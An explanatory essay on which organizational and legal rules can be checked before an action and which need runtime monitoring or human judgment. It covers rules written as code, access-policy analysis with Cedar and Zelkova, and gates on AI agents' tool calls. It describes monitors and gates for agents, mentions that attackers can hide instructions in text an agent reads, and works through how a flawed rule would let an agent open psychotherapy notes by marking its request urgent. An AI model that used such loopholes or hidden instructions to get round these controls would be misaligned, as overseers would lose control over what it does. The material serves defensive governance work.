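# Which organizational and legal policies can be checked before action, and which need runtime monitoring or judgment

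## Policies, actions and the moments at which a rule can be checked

A policy is a written set of rules, from a law or an organization, about what people and systems may, must or must not do. Each rule is a clause. A hospital works under several policies at once: federal privacy law, its own payment rules, and perhaps a security standard for its software. Some clauses are easy to check ahead of time. For example, an administrator can read a table of permissions to confirm that an account has no right to open a certain kind of file. Other clauses depend on events. Applying a daily spending limit requires adding up the day's earlier payments. Still other clauses require judgment, such as one that allows only "necessary" disclosures.

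Organizations that give office work to AI agents now face the practical question of how much of this checking a machine can do, and when. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 75% of leaders at large enterprises named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents.

### Agents, actions and traces

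Kaptein and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that takes a task in ordinary language and carries it out step by step, while a language model determines at run time which steps to take, in what order and how many. A language model on its own only produces text. It affects the world through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software provides, such as a database query, a payment form or an email account. In a tool call, the model's output names a tool and supplies the inputs (such as a recipient, an amount or an attachment), and the software executes the request. Most of the actions that a policy governs in such a system are tool calls.

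A trace is the sequence of actions a system has taken, with their data and times. Kaptein and colleagues call this an "execution path" and record the type, input and output of each step. They have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands, and the same agent may take different paths on the same task. The order of steps matters. An agent does nothing wrong by reading a customer database, and may do nothing wrong by emailing an outside address, but a read followed by an email can be a leak. Inspecting either step alone would not reveal it.

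A live trace is also unfinished. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) distinguishes a system's run, which may go on forever, from the finite part observed so far. Every violation of a "never do this" rule (a safety property) appears at a definite point in a finite trace, but no finite trace can show that a rule requiring something to happen eventually (a liveness property) has been broken.

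### Seven clauses for one hospital

Suppose a hospital has an office agent that answers records requests, prepares payments and sends documents. The agent must follow seven clauses. Five are adapted from the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the US regulation on health information, as published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The other two, B and C, are the kind of rule a finance office writes for itself.

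- (A) The agent may never hold permission to open psychotherapy notes. This is stricter than HIPAA, which with some exceptions requires the patient's authorization for any use or disclosure of such notes. A checker needs the list of permissions that the agent's account has or could acquire, and nothing about what the agent does.
- (B) Whoever requests a payment may not approve it. A checker needs the identities of the requester and the approver of the same payment, or else proof that no one can fill both roles.
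- (C) Payments to one recipient stay under a daily cap. A checker needs the proposed amount and the total that everyone in the hospital, human or software, has already paid that recipient today.
- (D) The agent sends nothing after the patient withdraws consent. A checker needs the order of two events, the withdrawal and the sending. HIPAA adds a complication, because an authorization becomes defective when the hospital *knows* of the withdrawal, so a letter that nobody has opened yet is a hard case.
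- (E) The hospital answers records requests within 30 days. A checker needs the date of receipt, today's date and some way to recognize an answer. The law allows one extension of up to 30 more days if the hospital explains the delay in writing within the first 30, and the health department's guidance, HHS's *FAQ 2050 How timely must a CE be?*, specifies calendar days.
- (F) Records may go to the police if the hospital believes a death was suspicious. The legal text, eCFR's *§ 164.512*, permits the disclosure if the hospital "has a suspicion that such death may have resulted from criminal conduct". A checker needs to know what somebody at the hospital believes.
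- (G) The agent discloses only the minimum necessary. A checker needs the purpose of the disclosure and a judgment about how much of the record serves it. HIPAA lets a hospital use standard protocols for routine disclosures, but most others need individual review against criteria that the hospital has written.

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) name the difference between C and F in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*. A predicate is a condition that is true or false of given things, such as "this recipient is on the approved list". They call a predicate objective if a program can settle it from logs or by calculation, and subjective if it needs human input, as in their example of the suspicious death. Another of their examples resembles clause E, but requires the answer "at the earliest feasible time" as well as within 30 days. The deadline is objective, but feasibility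 is subjective. They also treat whether the message really contains the requested record as subjective, since the message may be free text. A single clause can therefore contain both kinds of predicate, and including a number does not make the whole clause objective.

An objective fact may still be missing when someone needs it. Garg and colleagues list several limits of a log besides the absence of beliefs: it cannot record future events, the relevant record may be at another site, and past events may be missing from it. They therefore give each elementary statement one of three values, true, false or unknown. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes the same gap in agents. A violation is "policy-invisible" when the fact that makes an action a violation exists somewhere in the organization's systems but not in the text that the agent's model receives. Under clause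 D, for example, the withdrawal might be in the consent register while the agent works from an email thread that does not include it.

### Four moments of checking

A static check finishes before the system runs and uses only the policy text, the program, the configuration or the workflow. When it succeeds, the result holds for every run those inputs allow, including runs nobody has thought of. Leucker and Schallhart contrast model checking, an automatic method that examines all possible executions of a model of the system, with runtime verification, which examines only executions that the real system has produced. If the software behaves differently from the model, a correct proof about the model may be false of the software.

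Once the system is running, a runtime monitor can check the trace against the policy as the trace grows. Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as any device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict, and they argue that it needs at least three possible verdicts, true, false and inconclusive. If no answer has been sent by day 12, the verdict on clause E is inconclusive, because the clause could still be satisfied or violated in the remaining 18 days.

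Many runtime monitors only raise an alert, and the action goes ahead unless a person steps in. A gate is a runtime monitor that can refuse an action before it takes effect. For an agent, the natural place for a gate is the tool call. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts one between the agent and every tool, where it can stop the agent from sending a message or moving funds even if the agent's access to the underlying data was lawful. The gate allows the action, refuses it, or passes it to a human reviewer, and it records every decision.

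An audit checks recorded actions after they have taken effect. Because it cannot prevent them, Kaptein and colleagues treat it as a fallback, but they point out that it is the only option when an organization uses someone else's agent and receives logs but cannot intercept actions. An advantage of checking later is that facts that were missing at the time of the action can become available. The algorithm of Garg and colleagues checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest as a new policy to check when the log has grown or a person has supplied a judgment. They designed it for audits, but it can also serve as a runtime monitor if the policy contains no subjective predicates or future obligations and the algorithm receives all the relevant past logs.

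*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and sorts them by when checking happens: 15 check before execution, 8 at run time and 6 afterwards, while 9 have no definite moment. The review found that papers use "runtime monitoring" both for systems that only observe and for systems that block. An organization buying a "monitor" should ask whether it can block actions or only observe them.

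### Why a check before the action need not be static

A gate can check an action before it happens and still rely on facts that did not exist until the system ran, so the policy it enforces may not be checkable in advance. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes customer-support software that refuses to execute a refund until three other steps have occurred: a ticket, an extension and a service credit. The same refund call, with the same inputs, can fail before those steps and pass after them, so its result cannot be computed before the system runs. *PolicyGuide* (2026) similarly blocks any tool call that changes data until results from earlier calls, plus the user's consent where the policy requires it, confirm the prerequisites.

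Other systems write the rules before the agent starts and check its actions against them during the run. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model reads the task and the tool documentation and writes a policy for that task before the agent begins. A separate component then tests every proposed tool call against the policy and returns refusals to the agent so that it can correct itself.

The term "pre-execution" needs the same care, because a check made before any action can still depend on something that only the run produced. Dantas and colleagues apply the term to methods that examine a complete plan before the first action, but a language model may have written that plan during the run, in response to a user's request. They add that most of these methods require a finite workflow fixed beforehand, and for those the check can be static in the strict sense. *Governance by Construction for Generalist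 Agents* (2026) describes another mixed case, in which a static technique is used during a run. Its agent writes code, and the system scans the code for calls to sensitive tools without executing it and pauses for approval if it finds one.

Kaptein and colleagues sort eight sample policies by whether a system can evaluate them before a task starts. It can check three in advance: whether the agent's definition has stayed the same since registration, whether its documentation is complete, and whether the current time is within permitted hours. The other five need the history of the run, and some also need the proposed action or a record shared between agents. The rule about hours may not belong in the first group, because it depends on the time, and a task that starts five minutes before permitted hours end may well continue past them.

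### What a static check examines

The term "static" is also ambiguous about what was checked. Someone who reports that a policy "passed static verification" could have checked the policy itself, the program or workflow, or the configuration, and passing one of these checks implies little about the others.

A check on the policy looks for faults in the rules, such as contradictions, gaps and exceptions that can never apply. Garg and colleagues' algorithm makes a limited check of this kind. Before searching a log, it inspects the form of each rule to make sure that the search will end. This inspection takes time proportional to the length of the rule. Policy checks are needed because a computer will execute a bad rule just as it would a good one. *ToolGuardian* (2026), whose policies are logic programs, warns that executable rules do not prove that a policy is complete, since a wrong rule or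 a missing exception still produces a wrong decision. It recommends tests of rule coverage and scenarios from independent authors.

Checking a program or workflow means looking for any route through it that breaks a clause, such as one that reaches "pay" without passing "approve". This suits a fixed business process. With an agent, the language model determines the route at each step, and Kaptein and colleagues conclude that there is no single behavior to verify at design time. The program around the model may still be fixed, in which case one can check that program.

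A check on the configuration reads the current settings, which record who holds each role and which permissions each role carries. Clause B is an old case in computer security, known as separation of duty. The glossary entry *SoD* from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a static form, which defines roles that no single user may hold together, from a dynamic form, which applies the control at the time of access. Under the dynamic form, any authorized person may take the first step of a two-person operation, and any *other* authorized person may take the second. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, states the static policy more generally, requiring that no group smaller than a set number of users have all the permissions a sensitive task requires. The static form can be checked from the role table alone, but it is less flexible, because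 it bars a manager from holding both roles even if she would only ever approve other people's requests. The result is valid only until an administrator edits the table.

A static check can always settle a question only if the question is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always halts with the right yes or no. Clause A is decidable for a fixed, finite table of permissions, since a program can read every row. Whether an arbitrary program will ever send a given record is undecidable, so no algorithm gets every case right. The difficulty with clause F is instead a missing fact about somebody's belief. Once a doctor has recorded her suspicion, a computer can easily apply the clause.

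### Four views on where to check

Four groups disagree about where rules should be checked. Members of the rules-as-code movement draft or publish legislation in a form that a computer can execute, so that people can test a rule's consequences before it applies to anyone. Researchers in access control and formal verification try to prove properties of a system's permissions, configurations and workflows before it is used. Researchers in runtime verification check a system's trace of events while it runs. Legal theorists in one tradition argue that some clauses should be left to human judgment, in part because ordinary legal words have an open texture, with clear cases and a margin where their application is unsettled.

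## The case for writing law as code that can be checked in advance

Much law reaches people through software. When a household files a tax return or applies for housing benefit, a program applies the statute. Usually the legislature passes a text in ordinary language, and every agency, bank and software company that needs the rule separately turns it into code. The rules-as-code movement wants governments to write the code once, ideally while the text is still a draft, and publish it. The movement's best-known statement, the OECD's 2020 primer for officials *Cracking the Code*, proposes an official machine-readable version of some rules alongside the ordinary text. According to the primer, repeated private translation produces inconsistencies and errors, and policymakers have little chance to test a rule's effects before it binds anyone.

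Errors in programs that apply legal rules can be very expensive. Canada expected its Phoenix payroll system to save $70 million a year. Instead, according to *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024), more than half of the country's civil servants had pay problems, and the government faced $2.2 billion in unplanned costs. In the United States, the tax authority implemented a pandemic relief decree incorrectly, which left nearly a million people with the wrong payment or none, according to *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021). Supporters of rules as code conclude that such programs need the methods engineers use for other critical software, starting with a way to check the rules separately from the rest of the program.

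### A section of nationality law as if-then rules

The technical idea is much older than the movement. In 1983 a group at Imperial College London translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri et al., 1986) reports that Sadri, then a student, encoded about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help, and puts the complete Act at about 500 rules.

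Section 1(1) makes a person born in the UK a citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. It applies to births from 1 January 1983, when the Act took effect. Slightly simplified, the encoded version has three rules:

- Person X acquires citizenship on date D if X's birthplace is the UK, D is X's date of birth, D is 1 January 1983 or later, and X has a qualifying parent on D.
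- X has a qualifying parent on D if a parent of X is a British citizen on D.
- X has a qualifying parent on D if a parent of X is settled in the UK on D.

A user can then add facts, for example that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, Prolog works backwards. It looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each condition from other rules, stored data or calculation, prompting the user for anything still missing. Peter's place and date of birth satisfy the first three conditions. The last depends on William, who on 31 December 1982 was a citizen of the UK and Colonies with the right to live in Britain. Section 11 made such people British citizens the next day, so William qualifies and Peter has been a citizen since birth. On request, the program displays the chain of rules that led to the answer.

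The user had to supply these facts to the program, including Peter's parentage and William's status. William's right to live in Britain depended on an earlier statute that the group had not encoded. Checking the rules is therefore different from deciding a case. A check might prove that the rules give exactly one answer for every possible set of facts, but it cannot show that William is Peter's father.

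Sergot and colleagues treated vague terms the same way. Parts of the Act require "good character", which the Act does not define. Their simplest solution was to assume the condition holds and give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". Where the Act lets a minister extend a time limit in special circumstances, they wrote one rule for the normal limit and another that applies only if the minister has decided to extend it. The minister's decision is an input, like the doctor's recorded suspicion under clause F.

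### How code represents exceptions

Legislation often states a general rule and lists the exceptions later, sometimes by many pages. Sergot and colleagues mostly handled this with "negation as failure", where the program treats an exception as inapplicable unless it can prove that the exception applies. This is reasonable when the Act lists every exception and the relevant facts are on record.

A program that treats everything unproved as false gives the wrong result for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2) of the British Nationality Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent unless somebody shows the contrary. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program would conclude that the baby has no qualifying parent and refuse citizenship, the opposite of what the Act intends. The group translating the Act into code had to rewrite the condition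 so that only positive evidence about both parents could defeat the baby's claim. They also noticed a gap in the Act. If someone later identifies the parents and neither of them qualified, the basis for the child's citizenship disappears, but the Act has no provision for that. The group found this gap without a real child's case in front of them, which is the benefit that advocates of writing law as code promise legislators.

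Later systems, such as defeasible deontic logic, rank the rules explicitly. "Defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override another rule's conclusion, and "deontic" means that the logic has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) illustrates it with Australian copyright law. One rule prohibits anyone except the copyright owner from reproducing a literary work, and another permits fair dealing with the work for research. If a student copies a chapter of a novel for a thesis, both rules apply and their conclusions conflict, so the logic draws neither. The encoder resolves this with a superiority relation, a list of which rules override which others. If it ranks the research permission above the prohibition, the logic concludes that the student may copy the chapter. Whether the copying counts as *fair* dealing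 is again an input.

The logic can also express what happens after a violation. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) describes rules that end in a "reparation chain", a sequence of obligations, each of which takes effect if someone breaches the one before. For example, a tenant must pay by the first of the month or, failing that, pay with a surcharge.

Catala, a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed with lawyers, builds the ranking into each definition. Every quantity has a base rule and may have exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. To calculate the quantity, the program evaluates the exceptions first:

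- If no exception applies, it uses the base rule, provided that the base rule's own condition holds.
- If exactly one applies, it uses that one.
- If two or more apply, it stops and reports a conflict, even if they would all give the same number.

The main example in the paper on Catala, a programming language for law, is section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from taxable income. A later paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples. Suppose a couple who qualify for the higher cap make a gain of $400,000. In Catala the higher cap is written as an exception to the lower one, so the couple can exclude the whole gain. If the programmer forgets to mark it as an exception, both caps apply with equal priority, and the program halts instead of silently applying one.

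Catala programs also place each paragraph of the statute directly above its code so that lawyers can compare the two. The evidence that this works is limited. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 law students with no programming experience a two-hour session on section 121. By the end, seven said they could certify the code as faithful to the law, but only two of those seven had spotted a reversed comparison sign that the researchers had planted in it. The researchers reasonably call this encouraging after such a short introduction, but a reading by lawyers should not be the only safeguard.

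### What a checker can find with no case in hand

Translating law into code exposes some faults before any software runs. For this reason, the American legal scholar Layman Allen argued from the 1950s that drafters should use symbolic logic. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) gives his example of the word "unless". "The sale is void unless the buyer signs" clearly means that the sale is void without a signature, but it may or may not also mean that a signature guarantees a valid sale. Allen counted eight possible readings of one section of a US sales statute. Courts generally adopted only one because other sections made the meaning clear, so logical ambiguity does not always cause trouble in practice. Sergot and colleagues also found fewer ambiguities in the Nationality Act than they had expected.

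Other faults need a program to find them, and circular definitions are among the easiest to detect. If "income" depends on "benefit" and "benefit" depends on "income", the calculation has nowhere to start. Catala's compiler, which turns the source text into an executable program, maps the dependencies between definitions and rejects any that are circular. It does not detect conflicts between exceptions, which appear only when somebody runs the program on a household to which the conflicting exceptions apply.

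Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat to search for those households automatically. In their toy example, the normal income tax rate is 20%, households earning $10,000 or less pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. The rules don't settle whether a family with three children and an income of $9,000 should pay 10% or 15%. CUTECat starts with any household, such as one with an income of $50,000 and no children. It runs the tax program on that household and records the conditions that led to the result, in this case an income above $10,000 and fewer than three children. It then reverses one of the conditions and uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, to produce a household that fits the new combination. By repeating this, it eventually reaches a low-income family with three children and reports the conflict, using that family as the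 example.

The same search finds gaps, where no rule covers a household. It can also find unreachable rules, by proving that no household could meet their conditions. The search can finish, at least in principle, because Catala allows no loops or recursion, so any program has a finite number of paths.

Goutagny and colleagues tried CUTECat on the French rules for housing benefit, which come to almost 20,000 lines of Catala including the legal text. It generated 186,390 test households in under seven hours and found one conflict. The rules provide for people who share a flat and for people who rent a single bedroom, but they conflict for a person who shares a bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already found this problem by hand and asked the authorities, who thought the situation unlikely and gave no ruling.

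One conflict is too few to judge a tool by, so the researchers planted 20 faults in the code by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. CUTECat found all 20, in about half a second each on average. This is a strong result, but only for faults that make a program stop. If someone encoding the statute types 15% instead of 16%, CUTECat doesn't detect the mistake, because the program still gives every household exactly one answer.

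Dates cause a subtler problem because software tools round them differently. Section 121 gives a surviving spouse two years from the date of death to sell the home and still claim the higher cap. If the death occurred on 29 February 2004, the standard Java library ends the two years on 28 February 2006, while a common Unix tool ends them on 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) presents an analyzer that tries to prove that a result does not depend on how such dates are rounded. It flagged two calculations in the housing benefit code. After the researchers extracted some further durations by hand, it flagged 16 more, ten of which could matter only for dates before 2023. The analyzer can find an ambiguity, but someone with legal authority has to resolve it, because the direction of rounding is a legal question.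 French civil procedure specifies the direction for court deadlines, but other branches of law may leave it open.

With executable rules, drafters can also test an amendment by running the old and new rules on the same example households to see who gains, who loses and whether any result is surprising. Wong (2020), in *Rules as code*, compares this to software engineers' unit tests and mentions a banking project in which lawyers wrote more than 3,000 such tests. Wong also wrote that many tools for checking legal rules did not yet exist. CUTECat and the date analyzer have since filled part of that gap, at least for laws that consist mainly of calculations.

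### What governments have built

New Zealand's Better Rules programme began in 2018 with a three-week trial. Drafters, policy officials, service designers and programmers worked together to encode two existing statutes, on property tax rebates and on holidays. The OECD reports that they showed this was possible, but difficult when nobody had written the law with code in mind. The work led to a rebate calculator for people on low incomes and a planning tool for parents.

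Some of New Zealand's code uses OpenFisca, a French open-source platform for writing tax and benefit rules in the general-purpose language Python. Wong reproduces part of the rebate code and observes that only a Python programmer who has also read the Act could check it. France has built several public services on encoded rules, including LexImpact, which models a policy's effects before adoption. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the Australian state of New South Wales encoded its 2020 community gaming regulation, and that the consumer regulator built a compliance tool on that code. It also reports that an Australian federal pilot is now moving to a production platform, and that the French public finance administration has encoded parts of its tax law in Catala.

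The clearest case of a defect in an official system comes from French family benefits. Merigoux and colleagues encoded the whole calculation, which draws on 27 articles of the social security code, and their results matched those of the state's online simulator. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the researchers also read its source code, which is part of OpenFisca. They found that the programmers had missed an exception that exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap. OpenFisca corrected the error after they reported it. Publishing the code mattered as much as the new language, because outsiders could not have found the mistake in secret code.

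Encoding law by hand is slow. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* reports an informal estimate that a skilled coder can encode four or five pages of legal text a day. Merigoux and colleagues spent four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers on about 15% of section 121. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models for the first draft. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) predicts that models will do part of the encoding in advance, so that later cases can reuse the code. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) studies the conversion of statutes into executable models. In *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), one component translates a regulation into code and another checks the translation for lost conditions and exceptions, and the process repeats. The code separates three questions: whether the regulation applies, whether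 the party complied, and what legal effect follows.

These projects generally keep the encoded rules open to outside checks. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tests encoded versions of the Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized by comparing their output with records from outside the system. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it unsafe to draft in English and let a model produce the code unless something verifies the result. It recommends that language models translate, formal systems verify and people adjudicate. The checks described above could do some of the verifying, since generated rules, like handwritten ones, can contain conflicts and gaps.

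### Registers, and drafting law to suit them

Nearly all of these examples concern taxes or benefits, partly because such laws are largely arithmetic. Another reason, according to CRLP, the Computer-Readable Legislation Project of Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, is that many of the inputs come from computerized registers. A benefits agency can look up a claimant's age, address, income and number of children, which leaves officials few questions to answer. Criminal law has the same if-then structure, but no register records whether a defendant used reasonable force.

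CRLP does not think this limits encoding to tax and benefit law. It argues that a discretionary clause is one more point where a person supplies an answer, and that the code can guide that person to the right question and then to the next. It wants published code to explain the law and the English text to remain the law. It also warns that code based on a statute's text will omit whatever the text omits, such as case law or the general defense of duress. Departments, regulators and businesses would add their own interpretations on top, and each added layer would be easier to challenge in court.

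Governments that want automatic decisions go further and change how they write the law. Denmark has required new legislation to be digital-ready since 2018. Drafters should prefer simple rules with objective criteria, so that an authority can decide routine cases from data it already holds. Section 121 contains a small example of such a criterion. The statute requires the seller to have lived in the home for a total of "2 years or more", and a regulation defines a year for this purpose as 365 days, so a program can check whether the total reaches 730 days.

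The hospital could do the same with clause G, under which its agent may disclose only the minimum necessary. For routine requests from insurers, it could replace "necessary" with a list: name, date of treatment, and billing code. A program could then check every routine disclosure, and the hospital could examine the list for mistakes before the agent sends anything. Somebody still has to judge what insurers need, but does so only once, when writing the list, and can consult doctors and lawyers first. However, the list will sometimes be wrong for a particular patient. An insurer may receive a date it doesn't need, or may have to ask for a detail the list left out.

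## The case for proving properties of permissions, configurations and workflows before use

The hospital's list of fields that an insurer may receive is a small access-control rule. Access-control software decides whether a person or program may open a file, change a setting or send a payment. Designers of these systems want proof, before anyone makes a request, that the rules could never allow certain requests. They argue that applying the rules correctly to each request is not enough.

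Testing cannot give that assurance. Under clause A, the agent must never hold permission to open psychotherapy notes. The hospital could try a hundred requests and the software might refuse them all, but a request with an untested combination of group, folder and time of day might still get through. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, therefore promotes mathematical analysis that covers every possible request, as in *Introducing Cedar Analysis*.

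### How a policy language answers a request

An access request specifies the requester, the action, the resource and the context, such as the time or network address. For example, the office agent asks to open document 4417 at 10 a.m. The records software passes this request to a separate program, the authorization engine, which checks it against the hospital's rules and returns "allow" or "deny".

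Many programmers write such rules directly into the application instead. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) lists three drawbacks. Programmers can easily drop a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly, an auditor has to read the application's code to learn who can do what, and every change of permissions requires a change to the program. Policy as code avoids these problems by keeping the rules in separate files, in a language made for them.

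These languages differ in the facts that a rule can use. The simplest rules refer only to roles, such as "records clerks may open patient files". XACML, a 2003 standard, also lets rules use attributes, such as a document's type or the requester's department. The analysis tools that Cutler and colleagues found for XACML handle only parts of the language. Rego, the language of the open-source system Open Policy Agent, is more general and lets users define their own hierarchies and ways of combining rules, including what "allow" and "deny" mean. According to Cutler and colleagues, this freedom makes a full analyzer difficult to build. Rego is based on the logic language Datalog, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent.

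Cedar, which AWS designed and released as open source, has two kinds of rule, "permit" and "forbid". The engine allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. If nothing matches, it refuses the request. The order of the rules makes no difference.

### Turning a question about every request into a formula

Suppose the hospital has two rules:

- Permit: members of the records group may open any document in the patient files.
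- Forbid: members of the records group may not open psychotherapy notes, unless the request is marked urgent.

To find out whether these rules could ever let the agent open psychotherapy notes, a program can build a formula in four steps:

1. It fixes what the question specifies, namely that the agent is asking and the action is "open". Everything else stays unknown. R stands for "the agent is in the records group", D for "the document is in the patient files", N for "the document is a psychotherapy note" and U for "the request is marked urgent".
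2. It translates each rule into a condition on the unknowns. The permit rule matches if R ∧ D, where ∧ means "and". The forbid rule matches if R ∧ N ∧ ¬U, where ¬ means "not".
3. It combines them as the engine would. The engine allows the request if (R ∧ D) ∧ ¬(R ∧ N ∧ ¬U).
4. It adds the event that clause A rules out, which is that the document is a psychotherapy note. The complete formula is (R ∧ D) ∧ ¬(R ∧ N ∧ ¬U) ∧ N.

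The program then gives the formula to an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy logical constraints, including constraints on text, numbers and sets. Here the solver finds a solution in which all four unknowns are true, which means the agent can open a psychotherapy note by marking its request urgent.

If the hospital deletes the exception for urgent requests, the formula becomes (R ∧ D) ∧ ¬(R ∧ N) ∧ N. It can be true only if R and N are both true, but the middle part rules that out. The solver therefore finds no solution, which proves the property for every document, including future ones.

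A hospital also needs a rule that lets psychiatrists read the notes. With that rule added, the solver finds a new solution, in which the agent belongs to the psychiatry group and not to the records group. The agent may not be in the psychiatry group today, but clause A also covers permissions the agent could acquire. A forbid rule that names the agent prevents this access, whatever groups administrators later put it in. The proof does not cover an administrator who edits the rules themselves. When rights can change, no algorithm can determine for every system whether it could ever leak a particular right.

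### Zelkova and public files

AWS has used this method on its customers' access policies since at least 2018. Its analyzer, Zelkova, compares two policies and reports whether one allows everything that the other does. Customers can therefore write a requirement as a second policy, in the notation they already use. To check clause A, the hospital would write a policy that allows every request except those by the agent to open psychotherapy notes, then use Zelkova to check whether its real policy allows any request that this one doesn't.

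*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes a university course folder with a careless policy that lets everyone read everything, except that students may not read the exam answers. Any stranger on the internet can therefore read the answers and the class roster. In a subtler example, a message queue's policy requires a message's source to be on an approved list, but only if the request includes a source. Anyone can write to the queue by leaving the source out.

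Most customers never write their own requirements. They see the result of a built-in check, such as the label "Public" or "Not Public" beside each storage folder in the AWS console.

Some of these questions are very hard in the worst case. Policies can contain wildcards, such as "any file whose name begins with Exam", and Backes and colleagues report that these make the problem PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every input. Even so, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs three solvers at once and uses the first answer. If none finishes in time, or the policy contains something Zelkova cannot handle, it returns "unknown", which a careful administrator should treat as a failed check. Torlak (2026) reports in *SymCert* that AWS now runs Zelkova a billion times a day.

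Companies outside Amazon have copied the idea. Stedi, which stores business data for its customers, has to show that its own employees can never read that data, a requirement with the same form as clause A. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes an in-house analyzer that encodes AWS's policy rules for Microsoft's Z3 solver.

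Some practitioners doubt that anyone needs this much mathematics. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 conference talk, described building a simplified version of Zelkova and concluded that its formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this kind of problem. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) similarly found that simple checks without a solver could detect the structural faults in its rules for agents. A text search would certainly catch many dangerous wildcards, but it would fall short on the message queue policy. The safe and unsafe versions of that policy both begin with a wildcard that admits anyone, and differ only in what happens when the source is missing.

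### What Cedar leaves out, and what AWS has proved about it

An analysis is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if every violation it reports can occur. Torlak describes Zelkova as sound but not complete. AWS designed Cedar so that its analysis could be sound, complete and decidable.

For this reason, Cedar has no general loops, and its rules cannot change data or remember earlier requests. A rule can multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable. It can match text only against simple wildcard patterns, and can search only by checking whether something belongs to a set or a group.

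Groups still caused a problem because a solver treats memberships as unknowns. It might report a "violation" in which group A belongs to group B and B belongs to A, which no valid Cedar directory permits. Requiring that no group anywhere contain itself, directly or through others, would prevent these false alarms but make the problem undecidable. Cutler and colleagues noticed that a policy can examine only a finite number of groups, people and documents, and that it is enough to impose the constraint on those.

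They also built a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They used it to prove that a request is refused if no permit rule matches or if any forbid rule matches. Torlak extended the proofs to the analysis itself for five kinds of question, including whether two sets of rules ever allow the same request. The hospital could use this for clause A by writing a second policy that permits the agent to open psychotherapy notes and nothing else, then checking that the two policies never allow the same request. Torlak's proofs assume that the solver is correct.

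The proofs cover the Lean model, but customers run a separate program written in Rust. To check that the two agree, AWS runs both on millions of random inputs and compares the results, according to Lean's website. By 2024 this testing had found nearly two dozen bugs. The testing is good evidence that the programs agree, but it is weaker than a proof.

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar's engine ignores any rule that causes an error. If the forbid rule on psychotherapy notes fails because a document has no type recorded, a permit rule may let the request through. Cedar's validator prevents this by rejecting any rule that reads an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. Cedar does not require users to run the validator, so the hospital should make it mandatory.

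These analyses are fast enough to run at every edit. Torlak's demonstration tool typically took less than 60 milliseconds per question on all eight of Cedar's published example applications, and it found redundant or overridden rules in three of them. Decisions on individual requests take microseconds. Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with Rego on three applications and found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster, depending on the application. Most of these researchers worked at Amazon. All three applications relied on nested groups, which Cedar handles directly and Rego has to compute. The researchers acknowledge that Rego would do much better if the application worked out the memberships beforehand.

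### Cedar rules for an agent's tool calls

AWS made this technology generally available for AI agents in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools refuses every call unless a Cedar rule permits it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that nobody can predict what a language model will decide, and that an attacker can hide instructions in the text it reads. It therefore recommends that engineers treat the model as untrusted and reason about the rules around it, which are much simpler.

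The system uses Cedar both before and during the agent's work. An administrator can describe a rule in English, and a language model drafts it in Cedar. The validator then checks that the rule refers to real tools and inputs, and the solver looks for faults such as a condition that no request could meet. When the administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, another analysis examines them together and blocks the attachment if, for example, a forbid rule entirely cancels a permit rule. These checks are static, but once the agent is running, the gateway acts as a gate, allowing or refusing each call that passes through it. It also hides from the agent any tool that the rules would always refuse.

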